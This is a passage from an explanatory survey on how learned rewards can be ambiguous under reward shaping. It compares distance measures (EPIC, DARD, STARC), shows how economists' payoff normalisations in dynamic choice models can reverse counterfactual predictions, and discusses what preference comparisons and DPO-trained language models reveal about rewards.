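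The distance is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order in that environment. Beyond that, let W be the worst true loss from switching between two policies when the learned reward rates the new one at least as highly as the old. As a share of the gap between the best and worst possible true returns, W satisfies

L · d ≤ W ≤ U · d

with positive constants L and U that depend on the environment but not on the rewards. A small distance is therefore both sufficient and necessary for a small worst-case loss, and any other measure with this property agrees with STARC up to constant factors. Geometrically, STARC measures the angle between two rewards after removing the directions perpendicular to all differences between occupancy measures.

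The lower bound concerns the worst pair of policies, so a large distance doesn't prove that the optimal policy for the learned reward is bad. EPIC has no lower bound. Gleave and colleagues explain that no measure can have one for arbitrary environments, because if the next state is random whatever the agent does, optimizing a wrong reward may not lower the true return.

Skalse and colleagues compared the measures on 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments with 32 states. The correlation between distance and actual loss was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the STARC measure above. They computed the loss under the same dynamics that they gave to STARC, so the experiment did not test transfer to new dynamics.

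In larger environments, the value function has to be estimated. On a simulated robot arm, the estimated distance between a reward and its shaped version was about 0.9, although the true distance was 0, and the estimated distance between a reward and its negative was about 1.7. The estimates still ranked the rewards sensibly. Nyanhongo and colleagues object that computing value functions brings back much of the computation that such measures are meant to avoid.

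### Should shaping-equivalent rewards count as identical?

For transition-based shaping, the answer is yes, and every measure here agrees. By the 1999 theorem, a positive distance would be a false alarm.

The measures differ in how they treat averaged shaping terms. The three-state example, in which left led to B and right led to C before the swap, is small enough to compute them exactly. The table compares the true reward with its shaped versions for Φ(B) = 10. All states and actions have equal weight, the end of the episode counts as a fourth state, and STARC's scale runs from 0 to 1, like those of the other measures.

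| Measure | Transition-based shaping | Averaged shaping |
|---|---|---|
| EPIC | 0 | 0.96 |
| DARD, training dynamics | 0 | 0 |
| DARD, swapped dynamics | 0 | 1 |
| STARC, training dynamics | 0 | 0 |
| STARC, swapped dynamics | 0 | 1 |

Under the training dynamics, STARC always gives an averaged shaping term a distance of zero, because such a term is a combination of shaping and redistribution. That is correct for the training environment, and dangerous only if someone assumes it also holds in a different one. Skalse and colleagues advise using the dynamics of the environment where the reward will be evaluated, and under the swapped dynamics STARC gives the maximum distance. DARD gives the same distances here, but its distance under the training dynamics is zero only because the example is so short. In a longer task, part of the averaged term would usually remain.

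EPIC detects the problem without information about the swap, since it treats two rewards as identical only if rescaling and transition-based shaping account for all their differences. The objection about impossible transitions also has less force here. A state-action reward containing an averaged shaping term ignores the next state, so it has the same value on an impossible transition as on a possible one with the same state and action. Wulfe and colleagues give a similar reason for EPIC's good results in the point-mass maze, where the learned rewards mostly ignored the next state. Arbitrary values can still enter through actions absent from the training data.

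A drawback of EPIC is that it also counts differences that a particular change in dynamics would never expose. With Φ(B) = 0.4, the agent still chooses correctly after the swap, and STARC under the swapped dynamics is 0, while EPIC gives 0.24. Gleave and colleagues give a similar example in a gridworld. Two rewards share an optimal policy as long as every move works as intended, but their EPIC distance is 0.27 because one of them favours a detour away from a cliff when the ground is slippery. This difference matters only if the ground will ever be slippery.

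Lazzati and Metelli account for this dependence by defining the loss for a learned reward according to its intended application, such as planning under a given transition model. An evaluator who can sample from the new environment can do much the same with STARC, and computing it under the old dynamics as well helps locate the fault. If the learned reward is far from the reference in both environments, the learner fitted it badly. If it is close in the old environment but far in the new one, the fit was good, and the error comes from something that could not be learned in the old environment. An evaluator who doesn't yet know the new dynamics has to use EPIC instead and accept some false alarms.

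## Evidence from human choices: economic data and preference comparisons

In the simulations, researchers knew the true reward because they had written it. Economists have long inferred rewards from the choices of real people and firms, and they found the same ambiguity before the term "inverse reinforcement learning" existed. AI developers more often ask people to compare pieces of behaviour, which removes much of this ambiguity if people make the comparisons in the way the learner assumes.

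### When to replace a bus engine

In 1987 the economist John Rust studied how a bus operator decides when to replace engines. In each period the operator either keeps a bus's engine or replaces it. The state is the engine's mileage, x. The operator pays running costs of c(x) to keep the engine, or φ(x) plus the running costs of a new engine, c(0), to replace it. Running costs rise with mileage, but delaying replacement postpones a large expense, so the operator has to plan ahead.

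Economists call this a *dynamic discrete choice* model, which is a Markov decision process whose rewards are called payoffs. Each option's payoff includes a random shock that the operator sees and the researcher doesn't, such as a mechanic being off sick. With the usual assumption about how the shocks are distributed, the choice probabilities follow the same softmax formula as those of the entropy-regularised expert with λ = 1, so Hao and colleagues cite Rust's model as an example of maximum-entropy IRL. In the economist's interpretation, though, the operator never makes mistakes and only looks random to someone who can't see the shocks.

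Like demonstrations from any single environment, the data do not determine a unique reward. The researcher observes only the probability of replacement at each mileage, so one of the two payoffs at that mileage can be set arbitrarily.

### Setting one option's payoff to zero

The usual solution is to fix the payoff of one option in every state, often at zero, and estimate the rest. Economists call this a normalisation. *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (2025) describes it as common in applied work, because researchers rarely have data on payoffs or values, but warns that it can affect predictions. Hao and colleagues used a normalisation in their sepsis study, fixing the reward for giving no treatment.

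It is easy to work out which reward this selects. Call the fixed option J. The normalised payoffs fit the same choices as the true ones, so they differ by an averaged shaping term:

r̃(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE_T[Φ(s')] − Φ(s)

Setting r̃(s,J) to zero gives

Φ(s) = r(s,J) + γE_T[Φ(s')], with the average taken under option J

This is the Bellman equation for an agent that always chooses J. The potential is therefore the total discounted payoff of choosing J forever, and the normalised reward includes this potential averaged over the old dynamics. If J has the same payoff in every state, Φ is constant and the normalisation is harmless in an endless task. Otherwise, the estimated payoffs of the other options may depend on the old dynamics.

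Rust assumed that replacement costs the same at any mileage. If so, setting the payoff of replacement to zero only shifts all payoffs by a constant. But the true cost may depend on what the old engine sells for. Norets and Tang (2014), in *Semiparametric Inference in Dynamic Binary Choice Models*, mention new bus routes as a change that would alter how fast mileage builds up. Suppose a longer route takes an extra $100 off a new engine's resale value by the next period, while an old engine is already worth only its scrap metal. With γ = 0.95, a researcher who has set the payoff of replacement to zero will overestimate the value of replacing the old engine, relative to keeping it, by $95.

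Norets and Tang give the exact condition for two options, 0 and 1. If the researcher fixes the payoffs of option 0 and gets them wrong by a list of errors e, one for each state, the predictions for new dynamics are wrong unless

[ (I − γT₁)(I − γT₀)⁻¹ − (I − γT'₁)(I − γT'₀)⁻¹ ] e = 0

T₀ and T₁ are the old transition matrices for the two options, and T'₀ and T'₁ are the new ones. Multiplying an error in option 0's payoffs by (I − γT₁)(I − γT₀)⁻¹ gives the error in option 1's payoffs that leaves predicted choices unchanged under the old dynamics. The estimates can contain both errors, so they predict choices correctly under the new dynamics only if T'₀ and T'₁ give the same offsetting error.

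### Which predictions depend on the custom

Economists usually want to predict what people would do after a change in policy or circumstances, which they call a *counterfactual*. Gao (2026), in *When "Normalization Without Loss of Generality" Loses Generality*, states the general requirement that the prediction must be the same for every set of unknowns the model treats as equivalent. Otherwise, the prediction depends on the choice of normalisation.

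Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, work through an example of a firm that enters and leaves a market. Entering costs 9, operating has a fixed cost of 5.5 per period, and closing yields a scrap value of 10. Demand is high, medium or low, and γ = 0.95. They solve the true model, then estimate the payoffs twice from the resulting choice probabilities, once with the scrap value set to zero and once with the fixed cost set to zero.

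| Choice | True payoff | Scrap value set to 0 | Fixed cost set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close down | 10 | 0 | 120 |
| Enter | −9 | 0.5 | −113.5 |
| Stay, high demand | 8 | 7.5 | 13.5 |
| Stay, medium demand | 0.5 | 0 | 6 |
| Stay, low demand | −5.33 | −5.83 | 0.17 |

The three columns differ only by shaping, though they look like three different industries. Setting the scrap value to zero gives a firm in business a potential of 10, which raises the payoff from entering by 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 and lowers the payoff from closing by 10. Setting the fixed cost to zero gives it a potential of −110, the negative of the discounted cost of paying 5.5 every period forever. All three columns imply that a firm outside the market enters 73.0% of the time when demand is low.

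If the government pays each entrant 0.9, all three models correctly predict that entry at low demand rises to 80.3%. Adding a known amount to a payoff is safe because it changes neither the shaping term nor the dynamics that make that term harmless.

A subsidy of 10% of the entry cost is also worth 0.9 in the true model, so its true effect is the same. But the entry cost is negative in the model with no scrap value, so the subsidy becomes a small tax, and the model predicts that entry falls to 72.5%. In the model with no fixed cost, the subsidy is 10% of 113.5, and predicted entry is 99.8%. The predictions differ because the percentage applies to the shaping term as well as to the true cost. Gao compares this to a day that warms from 1°C to 11°C, which is a rise of 1,000% in Celsius but 3.6% in kelvins.

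This problem can affect Rust's own prediction. He varied the cost of replacement and predicted how often the operator would replace engines at each cost. Kalouptsidi and colleagues show that choice data alone don't determine the new replacement rate if the cost changes by a percentage, for instance because mechanics' wages have risen. The prediction then depends on Rust's assumptions about costs.

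Borrowing payoffs from another group is risky for a similar reason. When Kalouptsidi and colleagues gave the firm the lower entry cost of a second market, its value when it was out of the market and demand was low rose by 20.2. The model that set scrap value to zero predicted a rise of 6.8, and the model that set fixed cost to zero predicted a rise of 484.8.

Removing an option is safe if the states and the remaining transitions stay the same, as was true for averaged shaping terms in general. Adding an option is safe only if its payoff and transitions combine those of existing options in a particular way.

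Changing the transition process can make equivalent rewards diverge, but it doesn't always. In another test, Kalouptsidi and colleagues made the three demand levels equally likely in every period. All three models correctly predicted that entry at low demand would rise from 73.0% to 87.0%. The potentials here depend only on whether the firm is in business, and each choice still leads to the same status. The average potential of the next state therefore doesn't change, and the residual δ is zero.

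### A prediction with the wrong sign

The result is different when the neglected payoff depends on the variable whose dynamics change. Aguirregabiria and Suzuki (2013), in *Identification and Counterfactuals in Dynamic Models of Market Entry and Exit*, simulated an industry, such as hotels or large stores, in which a firm must own land to operate. With p as the price of land, the true costs are

entry cost = 6.5 + p

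fixed cost per period = 0.1 + 0.03p

scrap value = 0.9 + 0.96p

There are two groups of markets with identical costs. In the expensive group the land price averages 10 and its expected value next period is 1.0 + 0.9p. In the cheaper group it averages 9 and the expected value is 0.9 + 0.9p. A researcher who studies the expensive group and sets the scrap value to zero, as most such studies do, obtains

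entry cost = 5.6 + 0.04p

fixed cost per period = −0.767 + 0.169p

At a land price of 10, the true entry cost is 16.5, but the estimate is 6.0 because it subtracts the 10.5 the firm could get back by selling. The estimated fixed cost is 0.925 instead of 0.4. The extra 0.525 is what the firm loses by holding its land for another period, since it could sell now for 10.5, while the 10.5 it expects from selling next period is worth only 9.975 after discounting. The estimated fixed cost therefore includes a forecast of land prices.

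The researcher then asks how firms in the expensive group would behave if land prices followed the process of the cheaper group. At any given current price, firms would actually be less likely to enter or to stay, because land would probably be worth less next period than under the old process. Newcomers would wait for a lower price, and existing firms would sell sooner.

The normalised model leaves this out. It treats land mainly as a cost of each period in business, so a lower future price makes business look more attractive. Kalouptsidi and colleagues note that its predictions go in the wrong direction. The expected price next period falls by only 0.1, so the error in the payoff for being in business is small, at 0.95 × 0.96 × 0.1, or about 0.09, but the firm collects it in every period it stays. Re-estimating the fixed cost in the cheaper group would raise it by this amount at every land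 price, so the researcher could wrongly conclude that the two groups have different costs.

Because this is a simulation, it shows that the custom can reverse a prediction, but not how often it has done so. Aguirregabiria and Suzuki discuss published work that might be vulnerable, including a study that predicted how exporters would respond to a 20% devaluation of their home currency, with the scrap value set to zero. Setting it to zero is safe if a firm that stops exporting has only domestic assets to sell, but not if it has foreign subsidiaries, whose value depends on the exchange rate. Kalouptsidi and colleagues are more reassuring about the field as a whole, noting that most published predictions with new transition processes change only outside variables, such as demand, that affect a part of the payoff the data do identify. Those predictions hold if the assumed form of the payoff is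 right, though in the land example it would not be.

Competition makes prediction harder. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) reports that when several firms interact, even adding a known amount to one firm's payoff can give predictions that the data don't identify. A subsidy changes what that firm does, and its rivals respond. Because those rivals are part of the firm's environment, changing its payoff also changes the dynamics it faces.

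### Checking the custom against land prices

Kalouptsidi and colleagues also tested a normalisation on real choices. They used satellite-based records of whether American landowners planted crops, covering 515 counties from 2010 to 2013, with records for 132 of them starting in 2008. An earlier model of these decisions had set the switching cost of not planting to zero, whatever the field's recent history.

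Choice data don't include the value function V, but once V is known, the payoffs can be calculated. The researchers treated the resale price of farmland as a measure of V, so they could estimate the cost that the earlier model had fixed in advance. For a field that had grown crops the year before, the estimated payoff of not planting averaged −$2,380 per acre (95% interval: −$4,050 to −$1,900). They rejected the hypothesis that the payoffs of not planting are zero at every stage.

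The two versions of the model still predicted the same long-run response of land use to crop returns, as the theory implies. Their predictions differed for a rise in the cost of replanting, which resembles a fertiliser tax, and in some cases even the direction of the response differed. Neither prediction involved new dynamics, but the potential clearly varies between states here, and that variation is what makes predictions under new dynamics unreliable. The test relies on resale prices equalling the value of land to its owner, which is reasonable when there are many similar buyers but doubtful otherwise.

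Other remedies resemble those in reinforcement learning. Norets and Tang suggest comparing people who have the same preferences but face different dynamics, which is like watching an expert in two environments. For example, workers with private and public pensions have future incomes that evolve differently. Chou, Ridder and Shi (2025), in *Identification and Estimation of Nonstationary Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, assume that payoffs are weighted sums of known variables, so they don't have to fix an option's payoff. Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues, in *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, study how far the data narrow down a prediction that they don't determine exactly.

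### What comparisons reveal

People choose actions based on averages over what might happen next. Someone comparing two recordings can judge what did happen, so comparisons can reveal more about the reward than choices of action can.

Skalse and colleagues work out how much more, assuming a particular model of human error. If G₁ and G₂ are the returns of two recordings, the person prefers the second with probability

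exp(βG₂) / ( exp(βG₁) + exp(βG₂) )

where β sets how reliable the person is. With β = 1, a recording whose return is higher by 1 wins about 73% of the time. As with the entropy-regularised expert, the odds reveal the exact size of the difference to anyone who knows β.

Their Theorem 3.8 covers comparisons of *fragments*, pieces of behaviour that can start anywhere and have any length. Unlimited comparisons of fragments determine the reward on every possible transition. The proof compares a single transition with an empty fragment, whose return is zero, so the difference in return is the reward for that transition. The comparisons therefore leave no ambiguity from shaping or redistribution. In the maze, the dry-weather expert's behaviour was consistent with a reward of 0 for reaching the exit and 40 for sliding into the ditch. One human comparison between a successful climb and a slide would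 rule that reward out.

Theorem 3.9 covers whole trajectories that begin at one of the task's starting states. Shaping changes the return of such a trajectory by −Φ(s₀), so it is undetectable if every starting state has the same potential. If two starting states have potentials of 0 and 5, comparing trajectories from each would reveal the difference. The shaping that remains undetectable is in its transition-based form, which is harmless under any dynamics.

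Both theorems leave the rewards for some transitions undetermined, which matters for transfer. Comparisons give no information about transitions that cannot happen in the training environment, and comparisons of whole trajectories also miss transitions the agent cannot reach. Rain in the maze only changes how often the robot slips, so a reward learned from fragments still works. But after the swap in the three-state example, going right leads to B for the first time, so the learner must guess the reward for that transition.

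The theorems also require people's mistakes to follow a specific pattern. If people never made mistakes, their comparisons of whole trajectories would reveal which is better but not by how much. Three outcomes worth 0, 1 and 10 would produce the same answers as outcomes worth 0, 9 and 10, yet an agent choosing between the middle outcome for certain and an even gamble on the other two should gamble in the first case but not the second. Skalse and colleagues point out that noisy comparisons are therefore more informative than perfect ones, but that this depends on the precise form of the noise, and that many other kinds would not reveal how much better one trajectory is than another.

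Real comparisons are also more limited than those the theorem allows, since nobody asks people to compare a video clip with no clip. If all the clips have the same length, adding a constant to every reward doesn't change any comparison, but it can change the best policy when the agent can choose to end the episode.

### Summed reward or regret

All of this assumes that people compare clips by adding up the rewards in them. Knox and colleagues questioned that assumption in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022). They taught people a delivery game on a grid, then showed them pairs of short clips from it and asked which clip in each pair they preferred. A model based on *regret* predicted the choices better than one based on summed reward. Regret here means how far the behaviour in a clip fell short of the best available.

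Two chess clips illustrate the difference. In one, a player gives up a queen to force checkmate. In the other, the player wins a pawn but misses the mate. The first player has lost material by the end of the clip, but a good judge prefers that clip because the judge considers what will happen after it ends.

If people judge by regret but the learner assumes they judge by summed reward, the reward that fits their answers is the advantage. An agent trained on that reward may repeat the old policy under new dynamics, depending on how people judge bad luck.

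In one dry-weather clip from the maze, the robot tries the ramp and slides into the ditch. In another, it steps into the corridor. With β = 1, a person who adds up rewards chooses the ramp clip 50% of the time, because neither clip contains any reward. A person who judges the *decision* chooses it 63% of the time, because trying the ramp was the best choice and the corridor was worse by 0.55. A person who judges the *outcome* chooses it 22% of the time, because the robot ends up in a better position in the corridor clip.

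A learner that mistakes judgements of decisions for judgements of summed reward assigns 0 to every attempt on the ramp, including failed ones, and −0.55 to the corridor. This is the averaged form of shaping, and it keeps the robot climbing the ramp in the rain. The same learner learns the transition-based form from judgements of outcomes, and the robot then correctly switches to the corridor.

Evidence that people judge by regret doesn't by itself show that the learned rewards will fail in other environments. In a game where every move works as intended, good decisions lead to good outcomes, so no comparison could distinguish people who judge decisions from people who judge outcomes. To tell them apart, a study would have to include good decisions that turned out badly and check whether people rated them lower.

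### Language models

Developers also use comparisons to train language models. People choose the better of two responses to a prompt. Developers usually fit a reward model to these choices, then train the language model to score well on it, with a penalty that keeps it close to its starting version, called the reference model. In *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), they skip the separate reward model and adjust the language model's probabilities to fit the comparisons directly.

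The trained model nevertheless contains a reward, as Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues showed in their 2024 paper *From r to Q\**. They treat writing as a decision process. The state s is the text so far, the action a is the next *token* (a word or part of one), and there is no discounting. If λ is the strength of the penalty and π_ref is the reference model, the best policy π satisfies

λ log( π(a|s) / π_ref(a|s) ) = r(s,a) + V(s') − V(s)

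The left side is easy to compute from the two models' probabilities. The right side is the true reward plus a shaping term with the potential V, the value of the text so far. When the shaping terms are summed over a complete response, the values cancel except for that of the prompt, because V is zero at the end. Both responses in a comparison start from the same prompt, so that value cancels as well. DPO can therefore fit the comparisons without computing V, and the comparisons don't determine how reward is spread over the tokens.

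The formula uses the value of the next state without averaging over possible next states, because appending a given token to a text always produces the same longer text. This is true in new applications as well as in training, so the shaping is harmless for single responses, and a developer could in principle use the learned reward to train a different language model. A length limit reintroduces a problem from ordinary shaping, because the reward for a response that is cut off still includes the value of its unfinished text.

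Conversations and tool calls are different because the model doesn't control a user's reply or a search result. When the model finishes a message or calls a tool, the next state is random, so V(s') in the formula becomes an average over the users or tools in training.

Suppose a model can give a partial answer worth 0.7 or call a search tool. In training, the tool finds the right page nine times in ten, which leads to a full answer worth 1, and otherwise the model gets 0. Calling the tool is therefore worth 0.9 on average, so if the penalty is small, the learned reward is about 0.2 higher for the call than for the partial answer. With a new tool that works half the time, calling is worth 0.5 and the model should give the partial answer. The learned reward is still about 0.2 higher for the call, because it depends on the text before the call and not on what the tool returns. A reward model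 that scores only the finished answer would avoid this problem.

No published experiment seems to isolate this effect. A drop in quality on new topics wouldn't show it, because a neural network can make errors on unfamiliar text whether or not its reward is shaped. A cleaner test would keep the prompts and scoring fixed, change only how reliable a tool is, and retrain two copies of the model, one on the reward recovered from DPO and the other on scores for finished answers. If the first copy kept calling a tool that the second had learned to avoid, shaping would be the likely cause.
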